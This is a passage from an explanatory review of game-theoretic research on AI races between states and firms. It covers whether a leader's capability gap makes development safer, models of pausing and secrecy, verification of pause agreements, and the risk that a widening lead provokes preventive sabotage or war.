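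The leader's haste can also make the laggard gamble. At an enmity of 0.9 in the table above, the laggard would wait if it could count on the leader to wait too, because it would have a fair chance of catching up. If both waited for as long as the gap lasted, the total disaster risk would fall from 41% to 3.4%. The leader's average score would rise from 0.49 to 0.76, and the laggard's from 0.16 to 0.31. But the leader could raise its score slightly further, to 0.78, by deploying partially while the laggard waited. If the laggard expects that, it has little reason to wait.

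A promise to wait only as long as the other side waits could solve this problem. If each state could see the other's deployments, a leader that broke the promise and set off the dangerous race would average about 0.56, compared with 0.76 if it kept the promise. A Markov-perfect equilibrium rules out such promises because they depend on past behaviour. Stafford and colleagues recommend studying other kinds of equilibrium, and real governments remember what their rivals have done. But the promise would do little to deter a state that could deploy in secret.

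A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution*, considers a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both sides have reason to keep such a pact without outside enforcement. When technological supremacy is very valuable, however, they can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Widening the lead could therefore make an agreement more or less likely, depending on how large the lead was to begin with.

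### How far the result extends

Stafford and colleagues tested whether the result depended on some of their simplifications. In one version, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The leader no longer needs to deploy early to protect itself, but a capable laggard still gambles when enmity is high enough.

In another version of the model, the third level is no longer perfectly safe, so even the most knowledgeable state takes a risk. This version also allows a two-level gap, between level 3 and level 1. Under conditions similar to those of Proposition 2, the two-level gap is more dangerous than either a one-level gap or a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's version of the technology works well enough. If enmity is low or the laggard's technology works poorly, the two-level gap is the safest.

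The result also holds with more than two states. With three states, a three-way tie is safest when enmity and the laggard's performance are both high, while a single leader with two laggards is safest when either is fairly low. In between, the safest race can be one with two tied leaders and one laggard. In that case, a leader that pulls ahead of the other might make the race more dangerous.

Safety improvements can also raise the risk of disaster in this model, which matters for the claim that a leader will use its lead on safety work. If the most powerful version of a state's AI becomes somewhat safer, the state may deploy it instead of waiting or using a weaker version. Stafford and colleagues show this in a chart with an enmity of 0.3. When full deployment has less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states always deploy fully. When the chance is above about 20%, both wait while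 there is a gap between them and deploy only partially if they draw level. When the model is solved at the chart's settings for a race with a gap, a safety improvement that cuts the chance of disaster under full deployment from 22% to 16% raises the total risk of disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

The paper doesn't conclude that safety research is harmful. At high enmity, states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, so making those versions safer reduces the risk. At lower enmity, the paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share an advance until it makes the most powerful version much safer, or work on a less powerful version that states could use instead.

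### Changing the gap on purpose

Taken literally, the result implies that outsiders could make a dangerous race safer either by helping the laggard catch up, so that it can compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing such a general lesson. They think it may be better to build trust between the rivals, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both from deploying an especially risky technology. They see the model mainly as a way to recognise dangerous moments.

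A policy that widens the gap, but not by enough, can make a laggard gamble when it would otherwise have waited. Jensen and colleagues similarly found that a small subsidy to one developer can be worse than none, though for a different reason. The model has no scale in months, so it can't show whether the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would make Chinese developers give up or gamble. That would depend on what a system one or two years behind the best could still do to the leader.

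Enmity also differs between pairs of competitors. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would cut corners to catch up with an American weapons project, but think Russia might. Two American companies are probably closer to the British case, because the loser would still live under the same government. A company may still take risks to avoid bankruptcy, or because its managers believe a rival would use powerful AI badly. But the model gives less reason to fear a gap between companies than one between hostile states.

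The model leaves out effort. Knowledge grows at a fixed rate and research costs nothing, so a laggard can't spend more to catch up or save money by dropping out. The laggard's chance of winning with a given version also doesn't fall as the lead grows, unless the leader goes first. Stafford and colleagues expect a different pattern if a large enough gap ends the race. Competitors would then probably work hardest and cut the most corners when the laggard was close to giving up, because a little more progress by either side could decide whether the race continued.

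### Discouraged laggards in patent races

Economists have studied when trailing firms give up in models of patent races, where the first firm to make an invention gets most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race in which even a tiny head start can make the trailing firm give up.

In the first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its research experience. One firm could make a profit by working alone, but two would each expect a loss if both stayed until the end. The firm that started first has more experience as long as it keeps working, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a rival. After that it won't quit, and the follower would lose money by continuing. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at the start, even if its chance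 of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

This result depends on the follower being unable to leapfrog the leader, or move ahead in expected progress. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways a follower could do so. If research has several stages, a follower can make a lucky early breakthrough and enter the next stage first. If firms see each other's research efforts only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. When leapfrogging is possible, firms that are nearly level can compete hard, while a firm that falls far enough behind drops out.

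Both conditions seem plausible in AI. New methods can change who is ahead, and secrecy delays news of a rival's progress. A trailing rival may therefore keep competing even when the published evidence suggests it should quit.

A laggard that gives up makes the race safer, because it puts no pressure on the leader and deploys nothing dangerous. Firms in a patent race drop out to save money, but a government that fears domination may be willing to spend far more than the technology would ever earn. Stafford and colleagues think that governments would usually turn to other technologies or other sources of power before the cost became unsustainable. They would then leave the AI race, but might still continue the wider conflict.

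In some patent-race models, the follower tends to fall further behind, a pattern economists call increasing dominance. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, includes Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 paper *Racing with Uncertainty* among these models. If AI races work this way, an early lead could grow by itself and eventually give the leader more time to be careful.

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, shows why a leader might not use its lead to slow down. In his model, two firms keep innovating and either can regain the lead. Competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to outstrip its rival and secure a lasting lead, while a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and stop its position from getting worse. The model has no shared disaster, so we can't infer from it how safe the leader would be. But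 it casts doubt on the assumption that a leader relaxes as its lead grows, because the chance to make the lead permanent may be a reason to speed up.

### Why competitors gamble when they are behind

A laggard can also raise its chance of winning by choosing a riskier method. Suppose it is four months behind near the end of a race. A reliable method would gain one month for certain, and a risky one has a 20% chance of gaining six months and an 80% chance of losing two. The risky method loses 0.4 months on average, but only it can put the laggard ahead. If only first place counts, finishing six months behind is no worse than finishing three months behind, so the laggard chooses the risky method. The leader has reason to avoid risky methods, because a large setback could put it behind.

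Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, worked out conditions under which the leader in a race without a fixed end chooses a low-variance technology, whose results are predictable, and the laggard chooses a high-variance one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, also studied continuing competition in which the players' choices affect the variance of their positions. Consistent with the theory, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants who were behind had a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development.

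In Liu's model, the follower can drop out of the race or try a "Hail Mary", a risky move that might let it catch up, named after a long, desperate throw in American football. The follower stays in while it is not too far behind, partly because it can still try such a move, and drops out if the gap grows large enough. The leader sometimes gambles too, to shut the follower out. When Liu removes the uncertainty from the risky move, even a tiny head start is enough to make the follower quit.

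A laggard may also gamble by taking a different route from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models competitors that choose where to put a fixed amount of resources. If the laggard follows the leader's path, the two tend to succeed or fail together and the laggard stays behind. So it chooses a different path even if that path is less promising, and on average the leader pulls further ahead. An AI laggard that did this would give up some of the benefits of drafting. It might also get less use out of the leader's safety work, because methods that work for one design may not work for another.

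In these economic models, however, a failed gamble leaves the gambler further behind and harms nobody else, so a high-variance strategy is not necessarily a dangerous one. An AI developer that bets on an unusual design may waste its money without endangering anyone, while one that skips safety tests may expose everyone to a disaster to gain only a few weeks. The models explain why a laggard would accept worse odds, but they don't show that it will gamble with safety. Stafford and colleagues reach that conclusion only by assuming that an early deployment can both win the race and cause a shared disaster. A laggard would have good reason to choose an equally promising gamble that risked only its own money, if one were available.

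## Models in which the leader can pause

In the models so far, a developer chooses its level of safety once or decides when to deploy. Real developers can also slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can do this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They find that if the risk is high enough, firms may slow down out of self-interest. But over a middle range of risk, their formulas imply that a wider gap between the firms can make the leader less willing to slow down, the opposite of the Δ/e result.

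### A race against a rising safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm that pauses keeps the capability it already has. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing, and neither firm can make it rise faster. The threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle.

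The frontier is the leading firm's capability. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk per unit of time rises or stays the same as the gap between them widens. The risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier, because systems that exceed the threshold are still in use. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The laggard adds no risk of its own.

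Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

Whether the firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant risk per unit of time that would make racing forever, starting from the threshold, worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risk. Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1 compares it with two cutoffs:

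| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race, and level firms can't keep pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing by both firms from every position |

If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk they avoid is smaller than this lower cutoff, each would rather race. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it loses its own growth while its rival's growth still reduces its profit. When the risk avoided is larger than this upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

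Firms have more reason to pace when safety progress is faster, the risk is greater and they are more patient. But if the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so even firms that would have paced earlier prefer to keep racing.

### Why a wider gap can make the leader race

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. These values put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard between them, at 0.9, so both racing and pacing are possible. The leader starts on the threshold, with a gap of 0.1. If it races, its expected future profit is 0.3448 times what it would earn in one unit of time at its present rate.

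Suppose the leader instead slows to the threshold's speed while the laggard races. The laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the laggard then keeps racing, the leader has to race too and scores only 0.3396, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. But if the laggard also slows to the threshold's speed after catching up, the leader scores about 0.370, so slowing down is worthwhile.

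Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a single gap, but their formulas also show how the answer changes with the gap, G. At these settings, slowing at once against a rival that will pace when level is worth 1/3 + (1/15)e^(−6G), while racing is worth 0.3448 at every gap. Working this out gives:

| Gap | Time until the laggard is level | Score from slowing | Score from racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
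| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

The two scores are equal at a gap of about 0.29. The leader slows down if the gap is smaller than that and races forever if it is larger, even though its rival is willing to pace.

The leader is more willing to slow down when the gap is small because it has a shorter wait before its profit grows. While the leader paces and the laggard races, the leader's own progress raises its profit exactly as fast as the laggard's progress lowers it, so its profit stays constant. Once the firms are level and both pacing, their profits grow without any risk. A wider gap delays that growth, which makes it worth less to a leader that discounts the future heavily. The laggard also has a reason to hurry, since narrowing the gap makes the leader more willing to slow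 down.

At the cutoff gap, the leader scores lower if it races past the threshold for a while and pauses later. This holds for pauses that begin 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 above the threshold. Properties that Fudenberg and Koh prove in their appendix extend this result to narrower and wider gaps. They also prove that, if the laggard will pace once it catches up, widening the gap never causes a leader that would otherwise race to slow down.

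In the high-risk region, however, a leader on the threshold paces no matter how far ahead it is. One of the paper's charts shows a case just inside that region, where g = 0.9 and the effective hazard is about 0.202, compared with an upper cutoff of 0.2. A leader already past the threshold may still race a little further before it pauses there.

The cutoff of 0.29 is measured in the example's unit of time, which could be any length. If the unit is ten years, the firms discount profit at 30% a year and the cutoff is a lead of almost three years. If profits, risk and safety all move five times as fast, the cutoff is about seven months.

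In the Δ/e model, the leader gets the whole prize by finishing first, so it can spend any lead it doesn't need on safety at no cost. Here there is no finish line. The lead itself earns profit, and slowing down gives it away. The two models therefore describe different kinds of advantage. A company that sells its best model every day is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's leader, while a government that only wants to avoid domination may care little whether it is one year ahead or two. (Fudenberg and Koh study profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.)

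The example is also relevant to Amodei's idea that the democracies can slow down by the amount of their lead. If the United States used up an eight-month lead this way, the benefit would depend on what China did after catching up. If China kept racing, the United States would have given up its lead for a temporary reduction in risk.

The problem could be avoided if the laggard agreed to pace straight away and stay behind. By the same formulas, each firm would then score 0.40 relative to its own present profit, compared with 0.345 if both raced, whatever the gap. Each could enforce the bargain by threatening to race if the other broke it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a threat can sustain pacing between firms that start level if and only if pacing is worth more to both than racing. When there is a gap, the obstacle is that the laggard would prefer a bargain that let it catch up, which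 would be worth about 0.47 to it at a gap of 0.1. Commentators in China who say that a slowdown would lock in the American lead are objecting to the bargain that keeps the laggard behind, which is the one a leader with a wide gap would find easiest to accept.

### When the rival's progress is secret

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns no profit and creates no risk. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond.

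Below the lower cutoff, firms can't keep pacing at any lag, and above the upper cutoff they can at every lag. Between the cutoffs, if the risk above the threshold never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

If the risk is 0.9 at every distance above the threshold and the other settings are unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time, or six years on the ten-year scale. If the risk is 0.6, the longest lag is about 0.09 units, or 11 months. Firms can therefore tolerate a lot of secrecy when they are very afraid of a disaster, but little when the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile.

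Outside evaluators are therefore useful for more than checking safety. One who works inside a company and reports on its unreleased models shortens the lag without forcing an early release, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to such disclosure. But disclosure can't give firms a reason to pace if they think the risk is low.

### A leader that pauses and a laggard that doesn't

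*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose once, at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or to pause. Profit plays no direct part in the model. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Pausing lowers a state's capability by 0.15 but ensures that its system is completely safe if it wins. Because a pausing state can still win, pausing in this model is more like developing AI carefully than stopping.

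A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. W measures the winner's advantage, and C measures how bad it is to lose control. Armstrong and colleagues scored a disaster as 0. Adding C lets the states fear a disaster more than defeat. These scores correspond to an enmity of e = W/(1 + C). If W is 1, enmity is 0.5 when C is 1, 0.25 when C is 3, and about 0.17 when C is 5.

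As the gap widens, it takes less fear of disaster to make the leader pause and more to make the laggard pause. The leader gains little by rushing because it is likely to win even if it is careful. The laggard is likely to lose unless the leader's caution lets it catch up. Roussel and colleagues call the case where the leader pauses and the laggard races "Subversion".

Working out their thresholds with W at 1 and a moderate amount of luck (the setting σ = 0.1, at which a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 73% of the time if both choose the same policy) gives these disaster risks:

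| Gap | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15% | 0% or 15% | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0% or 15% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |

Where the table gives two figures, both states pause if each trusts the other to do so, and both race if they don't. When C is 5, a gap of 0.1 makes trust unnecessary, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. When C is 3, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 rules out a mutual pause, because the laggard now races even if the leader pauses. Whether that makes the race safer depends on whether the two states would have trusted each other. When C is 1, a wide enough gap helps because the leader stops racing, although the laggard races in any case.

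The last result differs from that of Stafford and colleagues, who found gaps dangerous at high enmity. The difference arises because only the winner's system can cause a disaster in this model, so a desperate laggard can't do harm by deploying early, and a wider gap makes the laggard less likely to win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C, the cost of a disaster relative to the value of winning, are rising, and that a moratorium is therefore becoming more plausible. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. These show that concern has spread, but they are weak evidence that estimates of C have risen, because a government could take the danger more seriously and also come to believe that winning is worth more.

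### When fear of disaster doesn't slow anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that the size of a disaster from unsafe AGI has no effect on when states deploy. Tan compares the position of the first state to deploy AGI with that of its rival. The first state pays the cost of deployment, and it wins the prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster. Each state therefore faces the same risk of disaster whether it deploys first or its rival does, so the risk cancels out of the comparison.

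For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the winner takes the whole prize and each state loses 100 in a disaster. A state prefers deploying first to being second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it expects a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Between those values is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each state deploys at an expected loss because it thinks the other will deploy if it doesn't. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the region's upper limit rises to 262.5, but states still deploy at any prize above 12.5.

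Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, since firms in their model pace themselves when the risk is high enough. The conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions about what happens if one side waits. In Tan's model, if one state doesn't deploy, the other immediately deploys an equally unsafe system, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can hold back, and if they do, there is no disaster. Tan defends his assumption by saying that he describes a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to accelerate. His assumption still seems too strong for a leader whose rival can't yet deploy anything.

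Tan's model has no capability gap, but he makes two predictions about one in his discussion, without deriving them from his equations. If the leader learns from reliable monitoring that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can ignore the threat of being overtaken. In the example, it could refuse to deploy for a prize of 20, which level rivals would race for, and spend the time on safety research. This supports the usual argument for a lead, provided the leader can verify that lead. But near the end, the laggard might learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, and it might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. This second prediction is close to the result of Stafford and colleagues, and it also requires the laggard to be close enough behind to have a system to deploy.

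Tan does derive a result about developers that trust themselves more than their rivals. In the same example, suppose a state puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80% and its rival's at 70%. By its own estimates, deploying first lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. Because a disaster costs 100, this reduction is worth 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first for any prize at all. The more it fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to deploy first. A leader that believes it is more careful than its rival may therefore use its lead to finish early if it can't rule out a sudden advance by that rival.

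Sharing the prize works better in this model than making the disaster more frightening. If the loser received 40% of the prize, states in the original example would wait until the prize was worth 62.5, the same value at which deployment starts to benefit the two states taken together. Tan also considers a deposit that a state would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to be fully effective. He admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help.

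### A lead as time to answer cheating

If both countries agree to pause, a lead can also give the leader time to detect cheating by the laggard and resume before the laggard catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a laggard that starts six months behind. The laggard advances through its own research and through drafting, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. At the start, drafting accounts for 81% of the laggard's progress.

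When the leader stops, the laggard gains less from drafting as the gap narrows, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. This supports ChinaTalk's point that a leader loses less of its lead in a slowdown than many people expect. But the figures come from a scenario, and Gan chose the strength of drafting so that catching up would take 12 months, as in an example by the AI Futures Project.

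The 12 months shrink as the pause goes on, because Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power, doubling it every six months, so a laggard that cheats later can advance faster. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up, although the capability gap hasn't changed. The leader can make up for the shorter warning by monitoring more closely, but that costs more. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the laggard can catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years.

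A wider gap gives the leader more time. If the initial capability gap doubles and nothing else changes, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 16 months instead of 12. The catch-up time would then stay above the critical 6.89 months until about month 32, so doubling the gap helps the agreement about as much as halving the cost of monitoring. If the laggard is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, Gan finds that it can catch up in 4.4 months and that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

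The laggard also has to believe that it can respond if the leader cheats. Gan assumes that it has 12 months. A leader that is further ahead might need less secret progress to gain a decisive advantage, which would leave the laggard less time. If so, a wider gap could make the agreement more reassuring for the leader but less so for the laggard, and both have to accept the agreement. Gan's basic example doesn't capture this because it fixes the laggard's response time.

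In Gan's model, a careful leader can make the world less safe if there is no agreement. Some domestic rules, such as a monthly limit on risk, lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. These rules slow the leader most in the last stage of development, when the laggard can catch up and its systems are very capable but less safe. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid much of this problem, so the timing of the delay matters as well as its length.

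A company that slows down alone also has a limited effect. In Gan's model, three companies racing each other take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research, set at the level best for the companies as a group, would extend this to 69 months. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in his model each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

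## How a rival may answer a widening lead

The laggards in these models can race, gamble or hold back. A government that is behind can also launch a preventive attack to stop its rival from becoming stronger. If a growing lead provokes such an attack, the leader may never get to use its extra time for safety. This danger mainly concerns countries, since companies can't launch military attacks on each other.

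### Why the leader's promises may not help

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would win should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to go on treating its rival well, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. So the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

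Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 points, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each has a 50% chance of winning today, so war is worth 40 to each and an even split is better for both. In a year, the leader's AI will raise its chance of winning to 90%. War will then be worth 80 to the leader and nothing to the laggard. The leader will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 80, which leaves the laggard with at most 20. A laggard that expects this does better by attacking now, which is worth 40 to it.

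Both countries would prefer a permanent even split, which would give them 50 each. The leader would promise one today, but in a year it could get at least 80 by breaking that promise.

In this example, the laggard gains by attacking if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 20 percentage points, which matches the two countries' combined losses from fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell used more general models and similarly found that war can result when power shifts quickly and by a large amount compared with what the two sides would lose by fighting. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make up for each of its rival's small losses with concessions.

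The danger therefore depends more on how fast the gap is widening than on how wide it is. If the trailing country had only a 10% chance of winning and expected to keep that chance, it would gain nothing by attacking. A large, steady lead may be peaceful, but a country usually has to widen the gap to get one. With AI, the gap could widen very quickly if AI systems start doing AI research.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

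Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage a state that was close to dominance, and that fear of sabotage could stop states from trying to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them.
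2. Other states therefore see a project that is close to superintelligence as a threat to their survival.
3. They use spies and other intelligence to follow its progress.
4. If it gets too close, they sabotage it. They start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort.
5. The leader expects all this, so it doesn't try to get a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. If they are right, a country's rivals will stop it if its lead grows too large.

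A rival's threat to attack the leader might make the race safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, while an ordinary race speeds them up. The threat could then provide some of the slowdown that Amodei wants from coordination. But a leader that expects an attack also has reason to hide its progress, protect its data centres and get through the dangerous period as fast as possible, which would leave less time for tests.

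To make war less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of deterrence that powerful states would threaten sabotage anyway, so the sensible course is to make those threats stabilising.

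### Would an attack pay?

Return to the two countries in the example. Suppose the laggard would get 10 points after the shift in power and 50 if sabotage preserved today's balance, so successful sabotage is worth 40. Suppose also that a nuclear war would cost it 500. If we ignore smaller costs such as sanctions, sabotage pays when

40 × (chance that the leader would otherwise dominate) × (chance that sabotage works) > 500 × (chance of nuclear war).

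| Chance that the leader would otherwise dominate | Chance that sabotage works | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 20% | 0.4% |

A widening lead raises the chance of dominance in the first column, which makes a rival more tempted to attack. Critics of MAIM doubt that a government could estimate that chance well, that sabotage would work often enough, or that the risk of nuclear war would be low enough.

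One such critic, a researcher connected with the American research organisation RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a project on this scale would be hard to hide, because a rival could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. This only partly answers the objection, because a satellite that finds a data centre can't measure what the models inside can do. A rival might therefore miss a decisive advance, or attack a project that was never going to produce one.

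The same RAND essay argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker would need to destroy only enough to remove the leader's lead. If so, a long lead gives some protection, since an attack that set the leader back six months would erase a four-month lead but would leave 18 months of a two-year lead.

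Covert sabotage may also get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would be dangerously unstable because it would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. So better security, which a leader needs to stop a rival from stealing its models, could also leave the rival with only its most dangerous option, missile strikes.

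The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman add that a laggard might hope to keep a cyberattack or conventional strike limited, because the leader would also want to avoid nuclear war.

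A government won't go to war over AI unless it also believes that AI could be decisive. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that make such an attack more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper's findings suggest that an attack is most likely when leaders believe in powerful AI. So the more convincingly people who call for a larger lead argue that the winner will dominate, the more reason they give a rival to attack. Katzke and Futerman observe that Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

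Fearon, whose theory explains why a laggard might attack, doubts that AI would shift power so far. The worry is that a superintelligent system could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Fearon discusses this in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, the laggard's position wouldn't get much worse, and it would have little reason to attack. But a government might still act on an exaggerated fear, especially in a crisis.

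A rival seems unlikely to attack openly in response to a modest or slowly growing lead. The risk is higher if the leader's AI suddenly starts improving very fast and the rival can see it. Covert sabotage seems more plausible at any stage, because it takes fewer resources and the attacker can deny it.

A lagging state could also respond in ways that make an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state that is losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so that the state could still retaliate after a surprise attack. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to become a war.

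One way to reduce these dangers is to make falling behind less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for the arrival of AGI, whatever course it takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. Their proposals include making the AI ecosystem more resilient and finding ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They write for an American audience, but if China could protect itself the same way, it would lose less by being behind and have less reason to attack.

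### The trap in a decisive lead

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the usual case for a race to superintelligence defeats itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman say, a state can't race without a significant risk of war unless one of three things is true:

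- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing to build it, and the leader has no need to race either.
- It can hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, since spies got key information even from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. This means that the race must be very close.

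The last case challenges the claim that a larger lead makes a race safer. A rival that expects to win has less reason to attack, but in such a close race the leader has no time to spare for safety. If the leader gets far enough ahead to be careful, the rival may decide it has to attack. Espionage creates a similar dilemma. The lead disappears if spies can steal the leader's work, but the rival may turn to force if they can't.

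This argument is probably too simple, because a rival with no hope of winning might still decide that an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war. It also applies only to a lead that is close to decisive. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up closely enough to prevent a decisive advantage. A country might then have a year's lead, and time for extra tests, without threatening anyone's survival.

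Safety work gets harder if a lead is decisive. Katzke and Futerman reason that one system could overpower every army and every other AI only if AI had improved extremely fast. Researchers would then have very little time to develop new control methods, and the old ones might not work on a much stronger system. A leader could be at least two years ahead of every rival and still have only weeks between one dangerous system and the next.

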